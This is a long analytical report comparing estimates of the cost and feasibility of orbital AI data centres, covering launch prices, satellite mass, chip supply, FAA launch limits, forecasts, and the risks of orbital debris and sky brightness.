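Several groups have estimated the full cost of orbital computing, with very different results. Forethought assumes launch costs that Starship might reach. Nishball and colleagues start from today's prices and project them to 2050. Andrew McCalip, head of research and development at Varda Space Industries, keeps an open online model whose assumptions anyone can change. TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* gives the model's results as of 20 July 2026, along with the latest figures from Google's researchers,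 who priced only the launch of the power supply. BCG and Bain estimated how much more an orbital data centre costs than one on the ground.

| Model | Date | Launch price per kg | Satellite life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | May 2026 | $100 | 5 years | $35.0 billion per gigawatt over five years, against $36.8 to $42.5 billion on the ground |
| Nishball and colleagues | June 2026 | $1,400 to $1,800, falling towards $250 | 5 years, 10 from 2032 | $10.91 per chip-hour in 2026, against $2.49 on the ground; parity about 2040 |
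| McCalip | July 2026 | Set by the user | 5 years compared | $51.1 billion per gigawatt, against $15.9 billion |
| Google | June 2026 | About $3,600 today; $200 by the mid-2030s | 5 years | $14,700 per kilowatt per year today and $810 later, against $570 to $3,000 for power on the ground |
| Bain | 2026 | About $600 today; $50 to $100 needed | 5 years | 50% dearer per kilowatt today; could favour orbit by the mid-2030s |
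| BCG | Undated | Today's price, then lower | 5 to 7 years | 2.5 to 3 times the ground cost today, 1.5 times in a decade |

The launch price of $3,600 per kilogram for Google is an inference. The same calculation gives $810 at $200 per kilogram, so $14,700 must correspond to a launch price about 18 times as high.

McCalip's ratio of 3.2 is much worse for orbit than Bain's 1.5, but the two cover different costs. McCalip's $15.9 billion for a gigawatt on the ground is less than Forethought's $25.6 billion for the computing equipment alone, so his model must leave out the chips. Adding $25.6 billion to both sides brings the cost to $76.7 billion in orbit and $41.5 billion on the ground, a ratio of about 1.8. A July 2026 estimate in Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts the cost before chips at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground,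 a ratio of 4.4. Adding the chips lowers that ratio to 2.4.

Two of the consulting estimates are hard to reconcile with their own numbers. Bain says a gigawatt would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, or 23,000 tonnes, and that at $600 per kilogram the launches would cost more than the computing hardware. But at that price the launches would cost $13.8 billion, about half of what Forethought and others expect the hardware to cost. Bain must be assuming either much cheaper chips or much heavier satellites. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that a gigawatt in orbit would cost $170 billion, three times the ground cost, and says launch would have to become 70% cheaper for orbit to compete. According to Mint's *SpaceX’s $2.9 trillion value is built on AI data centers*, launch and satellites together make up $100 billion of that estimate. Even if all $100 billion were for launch,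 a 70% cut would leave a total of $100 billion, against about $57 billion on the ground.

A July 2026 model in RenewEconomy's *Should we send data centres into orbit*, built with the help of the AI model Claude, estimates that an operator would need to earn $11.30 a year for each watt in orbit but could achieve about $8.50. The project loses money in this model because its author expects orbital computing to earn less than computing on the ground. Nishball and colleagues report that AI computing on the ground earns $12 to $13 per watt per year, which would cover the cost in orbit.

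### The price of the satellite

The cost of building the satellite explains much of the gap between Forethought's estimate and that of Nishball and colleagues. In the 30.5-kilowatt example, everything other than the computers costs $3.1 million in orbit. Of that, $1.5 million, or about $49,000 per kilowatt, is for the panels, radiators, structure and assembly, and the rest is for the launch. Even if the launch were free, an hour of computing on such a satellite would cost about $5.40, more than twice the $2.37 it costs on the ground.

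In Forethought's model, the satellite, its launch at $100 per kilogram and an allowance for failures cost only $9,400 per kilowatt in total. David T, a commenter whose work touches on the field, pointed out that this seems to leave about $4 per watt for the thrusters, laser links, batteries, guidance, assembly and testing. He estimated that this was roughly a hundredth of what competitive satellite makers charge today.

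SpaceX can reasonably expect to build satellites for far less than other makers, since it launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025 and builds them on a production line. Forethought concedes that data-centre satellites need power and cooling equipment that nobody yet mass-produces. It doubts that this will be a major bottleneck, because launch will take several years to become cheap, which gives companies time to build the supply chain. Forethought seems right about the timing, but the cost of the satellites is still a guess.

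### Kilograms per kilowatt

The launch bill is the price per kilogram multiplied by the mass of the satellite, so a heavier design needs a lower launch price to keep the bill the same. A Starmind satellite at its licence limit would weigh 23 kilograms per kilowatt. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59, of which solar panels, batteries and radiators account for 29. Forethought's projection that 1,095 Starship flights would lift about 4 gigawatts implies about 41. The consulting firm Altman Solon thinks the panels, radiators and shielding need to weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt or less.

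| Satellite mass | Launch cost per kW at $1,500/kg | At $250/kg | At $100/kg | At $50/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 kg per kW | $34,500 | $5,750 | $2,300 | $1,150 |
| 41 kg per kW | $61,500 | $10,250 | $4,100 | $2,050 |
| 59 kg per kW | $88,500 | $14,750 | $5,900 | $2,950 |

In every row, launch at today's prices costs more than the chips. At $100 per kilogram, the launch costs of the lightest and heaviest designs still differ by $3,600 per kilowatt, or $3.6 billion per gigawatt.

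Bain says the next generation of racks has to weigh about half as much as today's, and Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy already weighs a third as much as the ground version. The lighter rack saves about a tonne on a satellite that draws 175 kilowatts, or 5.7 kilograms per kilowatt. That saving is worth about $8,600 per kilowatt at today's launch price and $570 at $100 per kilogram.

Turyshev calculates how much an operator could pay to build and launch a satellite without exceeding the cost of power, cooling and buildings on the ground, which is $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. For a satellite that weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit is $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Nishball and colleagues' satellite must weigh about a tonne, judging by its launch bill, so it costs around $1,500 per kilogram to build. That is above Turyshev's limit even before launch costs are added.

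### Five years or fifteen

A satellite's panels and radiators burn up with it after about five years, while buildings on the ground outlast several generations of chips. Nishball and colleagues spread the cost of the building over 15 years. They set the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, at 10.3% for projects on the ground and 15% for projects in orbit, because investors want a higher return from an unproven technology. The two rates converge over about ten years as the technology matures.

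These choices widen the cost gap between orbit and the ground. Excluding the computers, the data centre in orbit costs 8 times as much as the one on the ground ($3.1 million against $382,000), but 17 times as much per chip-hour ($6.29 against $0.36). If the cost is repaid like a loan, repaying it over five years instead of 15 nearly doubles the yearly payment on each dollar, and the higher rate adds another 11%. Even if the satellite lasted 15 years and investors accepted 10.3%, it would still cost about $2.90 per chip-hour, more than the entire cost of a chip-hour on the ground.

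Forethought's model spreads the cost of the satellites over five years and the cost of the ground facility over 20, but leaves out interest. This omission favors the ground facility, because interest at 10% a year raises the cost of something that lasts five years by about 30% and more than doubles the cost of something that lasts 20.

Keeping the satellite and replacing only its computers would keep its panels and radiators in use for longer. Tomaswick (2026) reports in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* that, in Turyshev's latest analysis, this cuts the cargo by 43% but the cost per calculation by only 10%. Much of the cost of an upgrade is presumably the new computers, which the operator has to buy either way.

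### Spares

The models also disagree about how to account for the cost of chips that nobody can repair. Nishball and colleagues assume 20% spare chips and expect to lose 5% of computing time to radiation. Dividing 1.20 by 0.95 gives 1.26, so they raise the cost of an hour of computing in orbit by 26%, from $8.64 to $10.91. On the ground, they add 5%. The extra $2.27 an hour in orbit is nearly as much as the whole cost of computing on the ground.

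Forethought adds its 38% only to satellite and launch costs. The model adds another 2% to all costs to account for satellites that fail completely, according to one author's reply to a comment on the report.

Forethought's method is better because it leaves out of orbit's cost the chips that data centers on the ground also have to replace. Using the 25% that the average loss implies, instead of 38%, would lower Forethought's $35.0 billion estimate by a little under $1 billion. In Nishball and colleagues' estimate, the spares matter mostly because the rest of the satellite is so expensive. If panels, radiators and launch became cheap, the same 26% would add much less.

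### What happens to old chips

Some critics say Forethought's write-off period favors orbit too much. David T argued in June 2026 that Forethought assumes the chips become worthless exactly when the satellite has to come down. An operator on the ground can keep running five-year-old chips if they still earn money. If much better chips arrive after three years, the operator can install them in the same building and sell the old ones. The satellite has to come down on schedule in either case.

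Forethought replied to several other comments on the report, but the discussion shows no reply to this one. The objection doesn't apply to buildings, which already last 20 years in Forethought's model. Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* favours the ground for the same reason, since the same solar and cooling equipment would last far longer there. The objection is strong for chips, which are the largest item in the budget. At a launch cost of $100 per kilogram, Forethought's orbital data centre is $1.8 billion cheaper than the cheapest one on the ground. That advantage would disappear if five-year-old chips kept just 7% of their $25.6 billion purchase price.

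Companies on the ground upgrade chips early when new ones earn more than the old ones, and an orbital operator who cannot do this is worse off. Altman Solon instead counts it as an advantage that chips in orbit can run until they physically wear out, without the early upgrades common on the ground. But operators on the ground are also free to skip those upgrades.

### How much there is to save

Chips account for most of the cost, whether on Earth or in orbit. The table shows the cost of each of Forethought's six scenarios, all for one gigawatt over five years, after subtracting $25.6 billion for computing equipment.

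| Scenario | Total | Without the computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

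Computing in orbit costs the same as the cheapest ground option at a launch price of roughly $120 per kilogram. That is about half the $250 at which the solar panel alone breaks even in Forethought's analysis, because the rocket also has to lift the computers and radiators, and some of the equipment it lifts will be wasted when the chips it serves fail.

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit costs about 5% less in total than on the ground. At $50, with much lighter servers, everything other than the chips costs less than half as much as on the ground, but the total falls by only 18%. If the satellite and launch were free, orbit would save 30%. Compared with computing on the ground powered by solar and batteries, orbit saves more, 18% at $100 per kilogram and 29% at $50, so it becomes much more attractive if gas turbines and grid connections run out.

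Lower running costs on the ground would narrow the gap further. Most of the running costs in Forethought's ground scenarios are for energy, and the rest goes mainly on staff and maintenance. A commenter asked why a data centre on the ground could not run without staff if one in orbit can. An author replying for Forethought agreed that the analysis leaves out automation, and that running costs on Earth could be very low with plenty of robot labour.

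Chips may also make up a larger share of the cost in future. Futurum Group reports that Nvidia's guidance for its next large systems points towards $100 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $6.5 billion saved by moving to orbit in Forethought's best case would be about 6% of the total.

Delay also adds to the cost, because chips that cost $25.6 billion and last five years lose about $430 million of their value every month they sit idle. If the chips had to wait a little over four months longer for a rocket than for a building on the ground, the lost value would cancel the $1.8 billion saving.

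## How soon and how much: rockets, chips and the alternatives on Earth

Forecasts of when AI computing will move to orbit differ partly because people mean different things by "move". It helps to separate four claims.

1. AI satellites work. Starcloud showed this with one data-centre chip in 2025, and Google with four in 2026. SpaceX hopes to launch the first satellites with a full rack in the third quarter of 2027, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026).

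2. Computing costs the same in orbit as on the ground. The cost models put this between about 2030 and 2040, provided that Starship becomes cheap to fly.

3. Orbit takes a tenth of new compute, which Forethought gives as an example of a meaningful share. Nishball and colleagues think data-centre capacity outside China could grow from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030. That is an average of 62 a year, so a tenth is about 6 gigawatts a year.

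4. Orbit holds most of the world's compute. If data centres on the ground reached 338 gigawatts, satellites would have to supply more than that.

Even if most new chips were sent to orbit in the 2030s, as Forethought thinks possible, computing capacity there would take several years to exceed the capacity already installed on the ground.

### Flights per gigawatt

The number of flights needed depends on how much a satellite weighs for each kilowatt it supplies. The table gives Starship flights per year at 14 kilograms per kilowatt (SpaceX's own figure for AI1), 23 (the licence limit) and 41 (implied by Forethought's slow scenario). It assumes each flight carries a full 150 tonnes.

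| Compute launched per year | 14 kg per kW | 23 kg per kW | 41 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 95 | 152 | 274 |
| 6 gigawatts (a tenth of new compute) | 570 | 910 | 1,640 |
| 10 gigawatts | 950 | 1,520 | 2,740 |
| 35 gigawatts (keeps 175 in orbit) | 3,330 | 5,330 | 9,580 |
| 100 gigawatts (SpaceX's goal) | 9,500 | 15,200 | 27,400 |

At the heaviest weight, launching 10 gigawatts a year takes seven or eight flights every day. Each satellite lasts about five years, so the flights have to continue to maintain capacity. A company that launches 10 gigawatts a year has 50 in orbit after five years, and from then on every flight replaces worn-out satellites.

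SpaceX says in its share prospectus that launching 100 gigawatts a year will take "thousands of launches per year" (quoted in Glenn Canales, 2026, *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*). The table shows that this is true only if the satellites are as light as SpaceX says and every rocket flies full. In November, Starship carried about a third of a full load.

Starship has never flown more than five times in a year, according to Clubic's *Le projet géant d'Elon Musk*. The world attempted 320 launches in 2025, and Falcon 9 made 165 of them (Jalopnik's *SpaceX To Build Second Spaceport In Louisiana*). Falcon 9 took five years to go from about 25 flights a year to 165. If Starship grew at the same percentage rate from five flights in 2026, it would make about 220 flights in 2036, enough to launch one or two gigawatts of computing.

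Starship's flights would have to increase much faster than Falcon's did for it to matter by the late 2030s. If they doubled every year, Starship would fly about 2,560 times in 2035 and could lift 9 to 27 gigawatts of compute. If companies were adding 200 gigawatts a year on the ground by then, orbit's share of new compute would be about 4 to 12%.

### Permission to launch

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often Starship may fly from each site. In May 2026 Forethought put the total at 145 flights a year, and Canales still counted about 145 on 1 December. According to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026), SpaceX may launch 25 times a year from Starbase in Texas. The FAA's review of pad 39A at the Kennedy Space Center covers another 44 launches a year. The remaining 76 would fly from Cape Canaveral, where the FAA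 still has to study airspace closures and flight paths and change SpaceX's licence (FOX 35's *SpaceX aiming for up to 76 Starship launches a year in Florida*).

SpaceX has asked to launch up to 100 times a year from Starbase and later up to 456. The FAA began reviewing this in October and is taking comments until 7 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026). The FAA has not yet published a draft of its study. If it approved everything, SpaceX could fly 576 times a year from the three sites, which is enough for 2 to 6 gigawatts.

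Computing would have to share those flights with Starlink. Mediasat reports that Musk wants about 100,000 next-generation Starlink satellites and that Starship can carry at most 60 per flight. Replacing them every five years would take about 330 flights a year. That would leave about 240 flights a year for everything else, enough to launch between 0.9 and 2.6 gigawatts of compute.

SpaceX therefore needs another launch site, and it plans to spend at least $100 billion on one in Louisiana. Jalopnik reports plans for ten launch pads, with construction starting in 2027 and the first launch in 2029. One flight a day from each pad would be 3,650 flights a year, enough to launch 13 to 38 gigawatts. Any large orbital buildout in the 2030s would probably have to launch mostly from there.

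Forethought thinks it more likely than not that launch limits won't block the buildout, because two executive orders in 2025 told agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews of launches. The FAA has since proposed a rule that would let it waive requirements of 13 federal laws, including the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act. Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*, objects that the agency's projections range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year, so it has little basis for knowing what it would be waiving.

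The present administration will probably grant most of what SpaceX asks. SpaceX now uses only about a fifth of its Texas launch allowance, so a shortage of working rockets limits it more than the rules do. Airlines may become a bigger obstacle than regulators. ArcaMax reports estimates that airspace closures for 44 Starship launches a year from Kennedy could disrupt up to 8,800 commercial flights during launches and 8,800 to 13,200 as the rockets return. That is up to 500 flights per Starship launch, and at that rate one launch a day could disrupt up to about 180,000 flights a year.

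### Is Earth running out of room?

Musk argues that shortages of power, turbines and permits will soon stop companies from building data centres on the ground. Nishball and colleagues test this by listing four sources of power that data centres can use.

| Source of power | Cost per megawatt of data centre | How much it could add | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections | $12–15 million | Enough to keep pace with chips until about 2027 | Waits of about seven years in northern Virginia |
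| Converted sites, mostly bitcoin mines | $10–15 million | 8–10 gigawatts within a few years | Few suitable sites |
| Generators on site | $15–20 million | Tens of gigawatts a year by 2027 | Turbine backlogs and air permits |
| New factories for turbines, transformers and other equipment | Over $20 million | Depends on investment | Special steel, copper and skilled labour |

American grids' spare supply, beyond what they needed for peak demand and reserves, fell from about 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025. Nishball and colleagues expect it to disappear in 2027 and become a shortage of about 40 gigawatts by 2030. They expect companies to respond by generating their own power, which would supply half of new AI data-centre capacity in 2028, up from less than 7% in 2025.

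Nishball and colleagues compare the fear of running out of power with the peak oil theory, whose supporters believed in the 1970s that world oil production was near a geological ceiling. As oil became scarcer its price rose, and companies began drilling in places that had been too expensive. Their methods improved, and prices eventually settled. Nishball and colleagues expect electricity for data centres to follow the same course, getting more expensive without running out.

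AI companies can afford much of this. In the Nishball model, an hour of a chip's time on the ground costs $2.37, of which $0.36 pays for the building, at about $12.5 million per megawatt. If the building cost twice as much, the hour would cost $2.73, or 15% more. In 2026, the same hour costs more than three times as much in orbit.

The comparison with oil is weaker on speed, because a higher price pays for a deeper well but may do little to shorten a seven-year queue or persuade a county to issue a permit. The expensive new oil fields also ended up supplying a lot of oil, and orbit could likewise become a large source of computing.

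### Chips run short first

Nishball and colleagues conclude that chips are already scarcer than places to put them. N3 is an advanced production process at TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker. They estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3's output in 2026 and about 86% in 2027. They also estimate that AI will take about 70% of the industry's wafers for working memory in 2027, up from 12% in 2023. Chipmakers can't add capacity quickly because they have to build a clean room, install the machines and then test the process. Nishball and colleagues expect some relief between 2032 and 2034.

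Moving data centres into orbit does not relieve a chip shortage. Every chip that SpaceX launches is one that a data centre on the ground doesn't get, so launching it adds nothing to the world's compute as long as the ground has powered space for it. Forethought also expects chip supply to limit orbital data centres more than launches will.

To make the chips, SpaceX and Tesla plan to build a factory in Texas called Terafab. Musk has said that 80% of its output would go to space. It would start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow towards a million, which is about 70% of TSMC's current output. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI hardware takes 354,000 wafers, more than 60% of them for memory. At that rate, Terafab would supply 3.4 gigawatts a year at the start and 34 at full size. SpaceX's goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take about three million wafers a month. Musk has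 also spoken of a terawatt a year, about 30 times what Terafab could supply at full size.

According to TechRadar's *SpaceX wants data centers in space*, SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that it needs significantly more AI chips than it can get now and has no long-term contracts with chip suppliers. It also says that Terafab may fail, and that neither Tesla nor Intel, whose manufacturing process the factory would use, has to stay in the project.

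### Permits and neighbours

Public opposition could still stop data centre construction on the ground while chip production continues. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that, by mid-2025, local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American projects. Each data centre needs its own approvals, while a satellite operator can launch many satellites under one licence. In Forethought's view, obstacles increase as companies build more on the ground but decrease as they build more in orbit.

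Nishball and colleagues model a world like this in their "Elon Musk" scenario. Construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and stays low for decades while chip factories keep expanding. Orbit is then the only place left to put the chips, and it could take high hundreds of gigawatts a year. By the early 2030s, computing in orbit costs almost the same as on the ground, partly because building on the ground gets more expensive. In their base case, companies overcome these obstacles on Earth, and using orbit remains optional.

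The "Elon Musk" scenario seems unlikely to come true in full. When a county refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it somewhere else, so opponents would have to win in nearly every country with cheap power. Companies can also build fast where they are welcome, as xAI did when it brought its Memphis site online in 122 days.

Rocket sites can face local opposition too, and people living near Starbase have sued SpaceX, Clubic reports. SpaceX's own plans also suggest that it doesn't expect to run out of room for data centres on the ground soon. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a conference in September 2026 that it aims to have 5 to 10 gigawatts of data centres on the ground by 2027, according to *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026). Even using SpaceX's own figure for AI1's weight, launching 5 gigawatts of capacity would take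 about 480 full Starships.

### The forecasts and who makes them

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | February 2026 | A few hundred gigawatts a year going to orbit by about 2031 | Runs SpaceX, which pays him partly for computing in space |
| SpaceX's prospectus | May 2026 | 100 gigawatts a year, with no date | Selling shares |
| Forethought, slow scenario | May 2026 | About 4 gigawatts launched during 2031 | Studies the consequences of advanced AI |
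| Forethought, fast scenario | May 2026 | Up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030 | Same |
| Nishball and colleagues, base case | June 2026 | About 30% dearer than the ground in the early 2030s, parity about 2040 | Sell their model to subscribers |
| Bain & Company | 2026 | Growth from the early 2030s; costs could favour orbit by the mid-2030s | Advises companies |
| Canales | December 2026 | A pilot fleet at most | Once worked for Viasat, which opposed Starmind's licence |

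Musk's forecast is hard to reconcile with his own launch target. Launching 300 gigawatts a year would take about 28,600 flights at the weight SpaceX gives for AI1, but SpaceX is aiming for more than 10,000 Starship flights a year by 2030 (Wall 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch Starship more than 450 times per year*). Musk also has a large financial reason to promote the idea. Part of his pay is in shares that depend on putting 100 terawatts of compute in space, about 1,000 times the power of all today's data centres (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk is going all-in on an unproven technology*). Nishball and colleagues valued those shares at $30 to $60 billion before SpaceX went public.

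SpaceX is more cautious in its prospectus than Musk is, writing that its orbital computing plans "may not achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning reveals little about what SpaceX expects. The warnings about chips are more informative because they identify specific gaps in supply.

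Forethought intends its two scenarios as upper and lower bounds, but even the slow one assumes rapid growth in launches. SpaceX would have 18 Starships in 2031 and fly each one every six days, or 1,095 flights a year. Starting from five flights in 2026, it would have to nearly triple the number every year. Four gigawatts would still be a small fraction of what companies add on the ground.

The fast scenario is already unachievable. It needs more than 10,000 flights in 2028, before the Louisiana site opens. SpaceX has two pads in Texas and is working on three in Florida, so each of the five would have to launch a Starship about every four and a half hours all year.

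The sceptics have commercial interests too. Griessel reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has questioned whether Starmind could supply a meaningful amount of AI computing. OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business and has ordered gas turbines for new data centres in Texas. Quartz cites a Citigroup projection that launch won't be cheap enough for orbital data centres until about 2040, which agrees with the Nishball base case.

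No forecast of large-scale orbital computing has reached its target date yet. Musk's claim that space will be the cheapest place for AI within about three years can be checked by early 2029. However, SpaceX has missed one earlier target. Forethought reported in May that SpaceX aimed to finish developing Starship by late 2026, but the company has still not flown the same upper stage twice.

SpaceX's target date for its first AI satellites has moved both earlier and later. In May the company wrote in its prospectus that it might begin deploying them "as early as 2028" (Dotan (2026), in *SpaceX IPO*). By July it planned prototypes for early 2027. In August Musk gave the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Insider.gr, and the target is now the third quarter.

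### If AI progress speeds up

Forethought's forecasts assume that AI does not transform the economy first. If it does, compute becomes more valuable and the extra cost of orbit matters less. Today, getting chips running six months sooner in orbit than on the ground would justify paying about $100 more per kilogram for launch. If chips earned ten times as much, it would justify paying about $1,000 more, not far below today's launch price. AI could also help engineers design lighter satellites and run the factories that build them. The price of the satellite is one of the least certain parts of the cost.

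Those gains would help orbit only if satellites were ready sooner than data centres on the ground, which they won't be in the next few years. Companies with scarce and very profitable chips will plug them in wherever power is available first, and there is still room on the ground. Robots that can build satellites could also build power stations and data centres on Earth, and could repair them there too.

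Faster progress would also make chips obsolete sooner. According to Forethought, new chips do five to ten times as much work per watt every few years. That favours data centres on the ground, where operators can replace their chips early.

AI is also becoming more efficient, which could reduce the need for new data centres of any kind. The research group Epoch AI, cited by Quartz, estimates that the computing a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, people would have to use AI 2.8 times as much each year to keep the same chips equally busy. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, has responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption, as when Britain burned more coal after steam engines improved.

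Spending so far supports Nadella's view. The four largest technology companies plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. The case for orbital data centres depends on that growth continuing into the 2030s, because a pause of even a few years would give builders on the ground time to catch up with demand.

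## Crowding, debris and pollution

If a tenth of new AI computing, about 6 gigawatts a year, went to orbit, some 170,000 satellites the size of Starmind's would be flying after five years. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds operate today, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*. The million that SpaceX may launch would be nearly 60 times today's number.

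### Why orbit can fill up

If SpaceX spread a million satellites evenly between 500 and 1,002 km, the altitudes in its licence, and they moved at random without steering, each would hit another about once a year. There would be one satellite for every 320,000 cubic kilometres, the volume of a cube 68 km on a side. Satellites at these heights travel at about 7.5 kilometres a second, and their paths cross. SpaceX gives the area of a Starmind satellite as about 800 square metres, so a satellite meeting others at 10 kilometres a second would sweep through about 250,000 cubic kilometres a year.

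The number of satellites that can fit in low orbit depends on how neatly operators arrange them, how often the satellites fail and how many collisions people will accept. Scientific American's *The battle for the night sky* (2026) describes a 2022 study that fitted 12.6 million satellites between 200 and 900 km, and a 2024 study that put the limit at 10 to 100 million, with hundreds of thousands of collisions every year. Hugh Lewis, a debris researcher at the University of Birmingham, told the magazine that low orbit already holds more objects than is safe. Tidier orbits could raise the safe density by a factor of 2 to 20, according to MIT's *Orbital Capacity*, but operators would have to coordinate their use of them, which they don't do now.

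Operators also want to put data centres in a small part of this space. A dawn-dusk orbit has to follow the line between day and night, so only two are possible at each altitude, one for each direction of travel. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) models half of SpaceX's proposed million satellites as 44 sun-synchronous rings with more than 11,000 satellites in each. Half of these rings are at altitudes between 707 and 744 km. Satellites in the same ring would be about 4 km apart, and the next ring would be less than 2 km above.

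Satellites in the same ring move together, so a 4 km gap between them may be enough. The danger comes from satellites in other rings. In *Rings in the Sky*, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) infer from the filings that SpaceX would have satellites orbiting in both directions, so one that strayed into the wrong ring could meet others nearly head-on at 15 km a second. Starcloud, Blue Origin and the startup Cowboy Space want to put another 160,000 satellites into sun-synchronous orbits at overlapping altitudes.

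### Kessler syndrome

In 2009 an American Iridium communications satellite hit a dead Russian one. The collision, still the only one between two whole satellites, produced more than 2,000 trackable fragments, about half of which remain in orbit. Each fragment can hit something else and create more. Kessler syndrome, named after the NASA scientist Donald Kessler, begins when collisions create fragments faster than the atmosphere removes them. The amount of debris then keeps growing even without new launches. An attack on a satellite could start this process as easily as an accident.

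Altitude matters because only air drag clears debris, and the air thins quickly with height. Fragments below 600 km usually fall within several years, while those at 800 km take decades or centuries. Lewis estimates 100,000 years for debris at around 2,000 km. Greenhouse gases slow this removal by cooling and thinning the upper atmosphere, which reduces drag.

Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, calculates two thresholds for the number of satellites a constellation can keep at each altitude. Above the first, the number of fragments from the constellation's own debris grows until it levels off. Above the second, it grows without limit. He generously assumes that orbit starts out clean, no other constellation exists, and satellites steer around each other and come down when they retire. Starmind still exceeds the second threshold, whether he assumes satellites the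 size of today's Starlinks or uses SpaceX's figures of three tonnes and 800 square metres.

For smaller constellations, the result depends on the design. At 700 km, the second threshold is about 40,000 satellites if they resemble Amazon's 490-kilogram ones and about 17,000 if they resemble Starlinks. Cowboy Space's planned 20,000 satellites would exceed it if they resemble Starlinks but not if they resemble Amazon's. At 1,800 km, the top of Blue Origin's range, the threshold is less than one satellite.

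The model shows the long-run outcome for debris, but not how soon debris would become a problem. An earlier version assumed that no satellite could steer, and Lewis concedes that its results were probably too pessimistic. However, staying just below the thresholds does not guarantee safety. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026), a mathematical analysis, proves that near the limit a run of chance collisions can start a runaway by itself.

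Old rocket stages the size of school buses orbit Earth at about 840 and 975 km. Darren McKnight of the tracking company LeoLabs estimates a 29% chance of a collision at the higher altitude this year. Starmind's highest rings would pass through the same region.

### What Starlink's record shows

Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026). Over the full year they made more than 355,000, or over 40 each. Each satellite recalculates its path every ten minutes and compares it with a US military catalogue. If a collision looks possible, it steers until the risk is below one in 30 million. The industry standard is one in 10,000. Forethought found no confirmed failure from a debris strike in roughly 27,000 satellite-years.

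The number of Starlink collision-avoidance manoeuvres has more than tripled since 2024, but it is a poor measure of crowding because some of the increase comes from extra caution. De Selding reported in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered the collision risk at which its satellites manoeuvre.

This is good evidence that automatic steering works for 10,000 satellites. It is weaker evidence for a million, because doubling the number of satellites in the same space doubles how often each one meets another and quadruples the total number of encounters. Lewis estimates that a million data-centre satellites would need a billion manoeuvres a year, or nearly three a day each, compared with one every nine days now. Forethought argues that the risk to each satellite does not grow with the number of data centres in orbit, which is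 true of the risk from dust and old debris but not of the risk from other satellites.

Good spacing could avoid many of these encounters, but Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the satellites, or 70,000 of the million, would be climbing to or descending from their orbits at any time. Many of these would have to cross other rings. Operators also need to know where other satellites are in order to steer around them. Bela reports in the South China Morning Post that one experimental Chinese satellite, Honghu-2, caused 1,143 Starlink manoeuvres in one year.

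Dead satellites cannot steer to avoid collisions. About 1% of Starlinks fail in orbit, and at that rate every generation of a million satellites would leave 10,000 derelicts. Regulators mostly assess satellites one at a time, which hides the combined risk. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, written for the Secure World Foundation, a space-policy group, Shi and Christensen (2026) warn that small risks add up. A collision risk of one in 1,000 looks acceptable for one satellite, but a million such satellites would have about 1,000 collisions.

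A severe solar storm or a software fault could also stop a whole fleet from steering. Lawler, Boley and other researchers maintain the CRASH Clock, which estimates how soon a collision would follow if operators lost control of every satellite. The estimate started at about five days in December 2025 and is now below three. Boley and colleagues think a million more satellites would leave operators essentially no time to react.

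### The night sky

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Lower numbers are brighter, and a difference of five magnitudes is a 100-fold difference in brightness. The faintest stars visible to the naked eye are about magnitude 6. The International Astronomical Union asks operators to keep satellites at 550 km fainter than magnitude 7.

Marcy (2026), in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, considers 5-gigawatt stations, each with a solar array about 4 km square. He estimates a station's brightness by scaling up that of a Starlink satellite, whose panels cover 105 square metres, by 140,000, the ratio of the areas. The station would have a magnitude of −5.5 to −7, several times brighter than Venus, and would appear nearly as wide as the Moon. He also calculates that a one-kilogram piece of debris would strike it at 10 kilometres a second with 50 million joules, the energy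 of about 12 kilograms of TNT. He does not estimate the probability of such a collision or the amount of material that would burn up on re-entry.

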